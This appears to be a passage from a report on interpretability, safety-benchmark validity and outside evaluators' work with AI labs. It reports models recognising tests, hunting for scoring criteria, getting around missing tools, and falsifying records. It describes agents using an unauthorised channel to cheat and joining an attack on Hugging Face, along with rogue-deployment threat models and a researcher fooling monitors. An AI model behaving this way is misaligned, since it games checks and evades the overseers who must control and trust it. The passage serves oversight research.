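Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also really improved. Even with that recognition suppressed, its highest rate of misbehaviour was below Sonnet 4's. On a research sabotage test, suppression raised misbehaviour only from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4, and on a financial crime test it stayed at zero. Transformer also stressed in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

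The true rate could be higher than 8–9%, because suppression may only have weakened the model's suspicion, and a model fully convinced the situation was real might behave worse. Anthropic also raised the opposite worry, that suppression might simply have muddled the model's reasoning.

Google DeepMind's team competes with Anthropic's but still holds this experiment up as an example. The team thinks the alignment test had stopped working and that interpretability researchers partly repaired it. The most effective tool was a direction from a single pair of prompts, which did better than the sparse autoencoder. Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple methods can beat complex ones. The winning method is much like the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so the case supports their advice about methods but counts against their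 view that studying a model's insides has produced almost nothing.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic anticipated this use in 2023, when he replied to Segerie that interpretability would probably be necessary for building good safety evaluations.

The result helped Anthropic's case for releasing the model, so in a sense it did give the company cover. It differs from safety-washing because the experiment could have come out badly. When the researchers ran it on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose further and in some cases passed Sonnet 4's rate.

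### Watching Claude Mythos Preview in training

In 2026 Anthropic used interpretability at an earlier stage, while it was still training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, researchers picked out features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks and similar concepts. They regularly sampled records of the model's training and flagged those where one of these features was unusually active. An AI system then sorted the flagged records and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying.

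In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria and found them. In another, it lacked a tool for running system commands, so it ran them from an application menu. In the most revealing episode, the task required the model to delete some files, but Anthropic had mistakenly left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

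Emptying the files was a valid solution, and a grader that checked only the result would have rewarded it. Anthropic worried that the reward might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones. People would probably miss this sort of problem without looking inside the model. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring turned up, though it doesn't describe the three episodes as unique to this model. In June, Anthropic reported a related finding about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless actions on a user's behalf. Its internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out.

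In 2025, a commenter under Segerie's post pointed to a similar result from OpenAI, which had compared an ordinary GPT-4o with a version that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Both scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the cheating version. The commenter thought this disproved Segerie's claim that interpretability was nowhere near detecting deception. It shows less than that, since cheating on tasks isn't a plan to deceive anyone, but interpretability did find a difference that the behavioural test missed.

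Anthropic's two cases show that researchers learned things they could act on, but neither shows a lab holding back a model because of what interpretability found. Readers also have to rely on the labs' own accounts for most of these findings. An outside evaluator can rerun a capability test by sending the model prompts, but checking a claim about "guilt" features requires access to the model's internal activity.

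### Does safety research speed the labs up?

Segerie thought that interpretability had already made AI more powerful. Researchers had used their understanding of induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern it has seen before, to design better architectures. A method much like the "logit lens", a way of reading a model's prediction partway through its calculations, had made models run faster. He expected more such gains, because engineers can easily measure whether a model has become faster or stronger, but nobody has an equally clear measure of safety.

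Amodei openly hopes to gain commercially from interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. For instance, some laws require lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending. He invited competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability too.

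This charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability has achieved almost nothing, because research that yields no insight can't speed anyone up. Segerie would answer that partial insight is enough to make a model cheaper to run, while catching a deceptive model takes much more. That is plausible for the examples he gives, but the gains in those examples are small next to what labs get from more computing power and data.

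### How Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks

The charge of speeding up the labs also applies to safety research outside interpretability, where some quantitative evidence supports it. Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a lab could train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

They started with 26 chat models and twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. In their data it accounted for about 71% of the variation. The formulas are:

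Capabilities score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities scores, safety benchmark scores), taken across the models

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two measures rank the models. A small invented example has four models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
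|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.70 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.32 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.06 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 2.08 | 70 | 50 |

After rescaling, model A has −1.34 for maths and −1.07 for knowledge. With two benchmarks that rise together, PC₁ gives each a weight of 0.707, so A's capabilities score is 0.707 × (−1.34 − 1.07) = −1.70. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on capabilities and on the safety benchmark, and *n* is the number of models. B and C swap ranks between capabilities and truthfulness while the other two models keep theirs, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. For resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), Σd² is 10 and the correlation is zero. A lab could expect to improve the truthfulness score just by building a stronger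 model, but not the jailbreak score.

The real benchmarks differed widely. Ren and colleagues changed the scoring where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
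| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

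For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary capability tests do. The team judged that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Stronger models did worse on the tests at the bottom of the table, which means a lab can't improve those scores by scaling up.

A small change in how calibration is measured can greatly change its correlation with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same set of questions, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can look better calibrated even when its calibration hasn't improved.

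Ren and colleagues also found Google DeepMind doing what they warned about. The bias test BBQ includes ordinary comprehension questions for comparison, and scores on these had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind has reported those scores as a safety measure. This is a clearer example of safety-washing than anything in the case against interpretability, although it may have been careless rather than deliberate.

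A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, users benefit, but the lab shouldn't credit its safety research. A safety technique can also improve a score on one fixed model, which the correlation across models won't reveal. The team replied to this objection that researchers had tried to agree on such careful comparisons before and had drifted away from them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team recommended checking the correlations again as training methods change. The study settles nothing about interpretability, which it left out because there were no established benchmarks for it.

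The team's explanations also fit interpretability. People tend to count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Companies report flattering measures when the public or regulators pressure them. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to please grantmakers. Only the second explanation depends on a lab's public relations, and the third can apply at a university.

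### METR's graph and Moore's law

METR's time-horizon graph is a different case because METR presents it openly as a measure of what agents can do. The worry is that publishing a trend helps it continue. Someone who built one of METR's tasks argues that, for now, the graph is more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public.

The builder compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. METR and the *New York Times* have made the same comparison. Carver Mead, who coined the phrase "Moore's law", argued in 1992 that the law was partly self-fulfilling. In his view, it was about "what you're allowed to believe". Chip companies accepted the rate as normal, saw that anyone slower would fall behind, and invested enough to keep up.

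If AI works the same way, METR's graph would matter if managers and investors treated its doubling time as the pace they have to match, even if labs never trained on METR's tasks. The partners at Sequoia did something like this when they extended the trend to predict agents that reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034.

One reader objected that the trend depends on computing power and research, whatever anyone publishes. That is right about the points METR plotted before March 2025. But computing power costs money, and the dispute is about whether investors would have spent noticeably less without the graph. The effect is probably small, because investors could also see the labs' revenue, their products and dozens of other benchmarks, though nobody has measured it.

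The builder prefers tests that favour a particular direction for AI. METR's monitorability evaluations measure how easily an overseer can catch a model misbehaving, so a lab that competes for a high score makes its models easier to supervise. Ren and colleagues would approve of a target like that, as long as a bigger model doesn't reach it automatically. Such a test wouldn't replace the graph, because a government that wants to know how soon agents could do a month of unsupervised work needs a measure of capability. The builder concedes that informing governments is the best argument for publishing one.

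### Goodfire

Goodfire, the interpretability startup that OpenAI has since chosen as an embedded assessor, openly aims for both safety and capability. It describes its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI" by understanding models as well as scaling them.

Alfour treats this as proof that Goodfire is a capabilities company. He ignores the moral language in mission statements, so he reads "we build capabilities for good reasons" as "we build capabilities". His opponent in that exchange wished Goodfire did less of this work, but thought it fairer to judge the company by its research. On this view, someone who believes the same understanding makes models both better and safer can reasonably build them.

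Alfour's rule is a good defence against public relations, because any company can write a noble mission. It doesn't tell us whether Goodfire's discoveries do more to make AI safe than to make it powerful, which we can judge only from the research. The accusation of relabelling seems weak, since Goodfire's mission includes the word "powerful". Still, a minister who hears only that an interpretability company is checking OpenAI's models might assume that the company works only on safety.

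Goodfire is also close to the labs. Anthropic invested in it in the same month that Amodei wrote that his company was putting money into interpretability startups. The two companies have also organised an interpretability meeting together, which Potts mentions in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

### Research that helps with both

Segerie objected that interpretability is dual use, and that a model trained against interpretability tools might learn to fool them. In the most awkward reply for him, a Google DeepMind researcher said both objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, so Segerie's real position seemed to be that AI development should stop for a long time. Segerie had already granted in his post that a version of his argument applied to alignment research in general.

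Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a pause is possible. People who expect the labs to continue regardless will welcome a tool that catches a badly designed training task, even if it also makes the product more attractive. But those who think governments could stop the labs will see harm in the extra profit and in the impression that the problem is under control.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, defended interpretability as basic science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, and that a principled understanding of deep learning is worth having for its own sake. He agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the subject. Segerie replied that this defence would justify any research at all. Potts argues more modestly that people who would rather do the engineering first and the theory later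 should hope somebody else is doing the analysis in the meantime.

Google DeepMind's team has a practical way to decide between Ngo and Segerie. It recommends limiting the time spent on curiosity-driven research, ideally to about two weeks, and then testing whether the insight helps with a measurable safety-related task, compared with the simplest available method. Sparse autoencoders often failed that test, while the steering of Sonnet 4.5 passed it. A lab could pass every such test and still gain more speed than safety, because the tasks measure only the safety benefit. To detect that, it would also have to report how the same research affected the model's capabilities, much as Ren and colleagues ask makers of safety benchmarks to do.

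## What have evaluators found and changed by working with labs?

Evaluators answer the charge of safety-washing by saying that access lets them learn things nobody could learn from outside, and that the labs act on some of what they report. METR's work between August 2025 and August 2026 is the best test of this defence, because METR published its terms of access and its disagreements with the companies. For two reviews it released both an early and a revised version, so readers can see some of what changed. But Alfour claimed that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release.

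### The pilot review of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote its first report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report on 20 August and later shared a draft review by its own stress-testing team. METR could also ask Apollo what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

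METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One concerned the reasoning that models like Opus 4 can write out before they answer, which people or automated monitors can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without behaving any better. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it may not have been. The company revised parts of the report and later explained in another model's system card how it had dealt with the problem.

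This is good evidence for the evaluators' defence. One of Anthropic's three main arguments was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and Anthropic's first answer to METR was directly relevant to that claim. Nobody outside the company could have checked the answer, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have doubted it until METR asked.

METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to find out whether theirs would match, but it completed only one interview before publication. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

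METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing about them, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. METR dropped more issues than those totals suggest, because some of the published ones were new.

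Anthropic said that working with METR and the internal reviewers had led it to "substantially revise" its threat models, its accounts of how a model could do serious harm. The company largely agreed with both reviews, and said in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it had published before settling every disagreement because the subject was too timely to wait. One commentator, in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, found the report's conclusion unsurprising but thought the precedent was important because no developer had previously made anything so close to a formal safety case.

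### Agreement on weak evidence

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would publish this one shortly after launching the model, so METR's review couldn't affect the launch. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later.

After the revision, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. It lists them all in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic had mostly considered how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, might produce dangerous goals, though other stages of training might also produce them.

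Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had some methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because a model may recognise that a scenario is artificial. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

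In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about a different risk, that AI could automate research and development, including research on AI itself. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate such work and wasn't very close to doing so, because it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

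Anthropic disclosed in its public system card that five of the 16 had first answered differently and that it had followed up with them. It also gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the problems they revealed. The lowest available answer was a less than 50% chance within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

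METR had already complained in March, based on public documents, that the follow-ups might have pressured staff. It learned about the miscounted answer only because Anthropic told it.

METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science. It also objected that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

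METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the survey by saying that one person hadn't directly answered and that respondents had been asked about only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model. These corrections make the account more accurate, but they don't make the survey better evidence. METR wanted larger and more neutral surveys, and measures of research progress that don't depend on opinion. It has since published its own assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and, separately, a proposal for keeping the public better informed about loss-of-control risks.

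### Four companies at once

In the three reviews, METR commented on a case Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR built its own case about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

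METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They didn't have the means to hide a large one from an active investigation, or to keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

Some of the evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) could only have come from the companies, which had privately reported incidents of misbehaviour to METR. METR also ran its own tests, which ranged from rebuilding complex programs to trying to hack METR's infrastructure. On hard tasks, agents routinely acted deceptively or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent doing anything egregious to gain long-term power.

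On 19 May, METR published a warning that it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Seven weeks later, agents in a test at OpenAI began to coordinate without permission, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so the incident was not quite what METR had described, but it was close enough to make the warning look well judged. The attack happened even though OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, so telling a lab about a danger is not enough to avert it.

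### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own records.

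OpenAI originally planned for two days of work at its offices. It first supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit, they had about 1,300 records, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the message board. They had also spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free model access. They expanded and revised their report after each return visit, so their complaints about the data had an effect.

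Other limits stayed in place. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using it too. The seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer didn't include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data, neither of which the investigators had.

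The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, many of which were millions of tokens long, even though copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved. Sol sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators next time. This reader thought OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. A third was glad of the report despite its limits, because it was much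 better than having only OpenAI's own account.

The second reader is right about OpenAI's power over the investigators, but the investigation seems to have alarmed people more than it reassured them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covered it alongside OpenAI's own report and said that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape from tests. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Readers are more likely to wrongly believe that outsiders examined the whole affair, when they looked at about a week of it.

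### Changes to tests and safeguards

The clearest case of outsiders changing a lab's safeguards came from an exercise that an Anthropic employee started. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company in February and March 2026, acting as a misbehaving AI to test the systems that monitor the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught a model that wrote down the same plans. According to a blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses, but not all.

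METR had also recommended in March that Anthropic extend monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it. The blogger reports that by August, roughly half of the tokens that Anthropic's agents processed passed through a monitor at some point. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic had many other reasons to watch its agents more closely.

Anthropic also acted on a finding by the UK institute, which reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discusses this incident and an earlier one, lists changes the company made over the previous month, and says it plans an independent review with METR. Because the announcement covers both incidents, it doesn't show which changes followed from the institute's report. The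 institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which shows that outside testers can cause incidents as well as discover them.

Anthropic found some of its most serious problems without outside help. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude models hacked real websites in three incidents during tests, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In its August report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. METR had been pressing it to be less sure, but the blogger who read the report for its security content attributes the change to the incidents.

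Anthropic's promises about future reviews are weak. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company's safety policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but hadn't done so for the August one.

### Has an outside evaluation held up a release?

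The closest counterexample to Alfour's claim involves Claude Opus 4. In the model's May 2025 system card, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had tested an early snapshot, found a worrying amount of scheming and deception, and advised against deploying that snapshot inside or outside the company. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, and METR mentions a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots that Anthropic had worked to remove. Apollo's advice may have reinforced a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway.

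Other cases are weaker evidence that outside evaluators changed a release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions advice on OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and an assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. It doesn't report that METR's work altered either release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and would use it only internally. thezvi suggests several reasons, including that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to release, but an outside evaluation isn't among them.

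After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI withdrew the main model involved before the outside investigators arrived. On 18 August it also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026). The investigators' report came out eight days later. OpenAI had seen earlier drafts, which may have contributed to the pause, but the attack on another firm had already given it reason to act.

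Alfour's claim holds up fairly well for finished models, but it is less damning than it sounds because hardly any of this work could have delayed a release. Anthropic had already launched Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 when METR published its reviews of the risk reports, and METR designed its four-company assessment to be independent of any particular release. Evaluators can't be blamed for failing to stop launches that had already happened, but these reviews also can't show that an evaluator could stop one.

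The May review suggests that if Anthropic had needed METR's agreement before releasing Opus 4.6, METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion about automated research on the company's evidence alone, or asked for much more. METR's own tests might have filled part of that gap before the launch, but the months of uneventful public use came only afterward. Anthropic released the model on an argument that an outside reviewer later found inadequate, and the only consequence was a better-worded report. This supports Alfour's point about tests without rules better than anything in his essay. It also shows that METR was willing to reach a conclusion that could have counted under a binding rule.

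### What the public record leaves out

All of these findings reached the public on terms that the companies had agreed to.

| Work | What the company could do | What came out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| METR, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
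| METR, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Nothing |
| METR, May 2026 (four companies) | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently before approving any of it | Some supporting details |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information, apart from the terms of the work | All but 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, and some context on how the main model was trained |

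The companies removed little from the three reviews, which is encouraging. But the table would omit any review that a company vetoed and any company that left the four-company assessment early. METR says it wants to end general veto rights, and none of the four companies could block the joint report.

METR also held some things back itself. In the four-company report, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies. The Hugging Face investigators said some of their drafting choices were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, though they stood by their conclusions. One reader of METR's newsletter commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

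Selection can hide successes too. If Anthropic's repairs to its monitors stop an agent from doing damage next year, there will be no incident to report. A lab might also drop a risky version of a model after a private warning from METR, whose confidentiality rules could keep it from telling anyone. Both are possible, but an evaluator who had achieved nothing could make the same claims, so they are weak evidence without records.

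METR's lists of the criticisms it dropped, and why, are the best records so far, but they have gaps. In March, METR withdrew a criticism about why Opus 4.6 had become more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, because Anthropic had privately explained the cause. METR did not share the explanation with readers. Labs could add to these records by publishing each outside recommendation with their response, including the ones they rejected.

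## What has placing evaluators inside the labs shown so far?

METR came to the labs as a visitor when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies said they wanted outside evaluators to stay.

Amodei made the most detailed promise, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the passage Gyges quotes, he asks every frontier company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding evaluators.

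Amodei argued that labs should slow down together, and he wanted evaluators embedded mainly to verify that labs kept such a promise, rather than to test models. He called embedding the key step in that verification. A company that agrees to slow down can't see whether its rivals are keeping their word, and neither can the public.

His precedent was the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is good for access, since a resident examiner sees records that a bank would never publish. It fails on power, which Gyges objected that the evaluators lack, and also on secrecy. Bank examiners keep most of what they find confidential, and the public can tolerate this because the examiners can force a bank to change. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, so how much METR can publish matters much more.

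### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the main terms. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories. These categories are fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

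METR had wanted to end general veto rights, which Anthropic still had over METR's reviews in the spring. For METR's 1 September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could still edit the draft before METR approved the final text. So the October terms were a real improvement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers in the headline that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still remove the evidence for them.

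A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter on what embedding should involve, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Several signatories work for groups that might do the embedding, such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they had an interest in asking for generous access and secure funding. They are also the people most likely to know how a lab can frustrate an evaluator. They asked for five things:

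1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
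4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR does fairly well against this list. On paper, METR's access is close to what the fifth condition describes. METR takes no fee, and it isn't the only evaluator, since Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. But Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it is also a large customer of Anthropic.

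Retaliation is a harder problem, because Anthropic can still end METR's placement. The signatories wanted protection against lawsuits and loss of funding, but even those protections wouldn't require a company to keep an evaluator it had come to dislike.

The rules on redaction differ more than they first appear to:

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit the whole text | METR signed off on the result |
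| METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Sensitive information in categories fixed in advance | Anthropic |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Anthropic |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Only what protects intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time | Not specified |

The November assessment allowed broader redactions than the October announcement described, probably because the work began in August, before Amodei made his pledge. It is therefore an imperfect test of the terms for embedding evaluators, but it is the best one available because METR had far more access than in its earlier work on Anthropic and published the results.

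### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters because a lab whose models help build their successors might move from one level of danger to the next faster than anyone can prepare.

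METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try out the models, and hadn't asked to.

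Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and found that they had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

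The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about as well. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

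Scores from the newer, unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. From public launches alone, an outsider couldn't easily tell such a change from one unusually good model. METR could also date each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which is a better guide than the launch date to when it began to affect research.

The interviews helped explain the numbers, but only roughly. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this very little weight, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for computing power and then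 fail.

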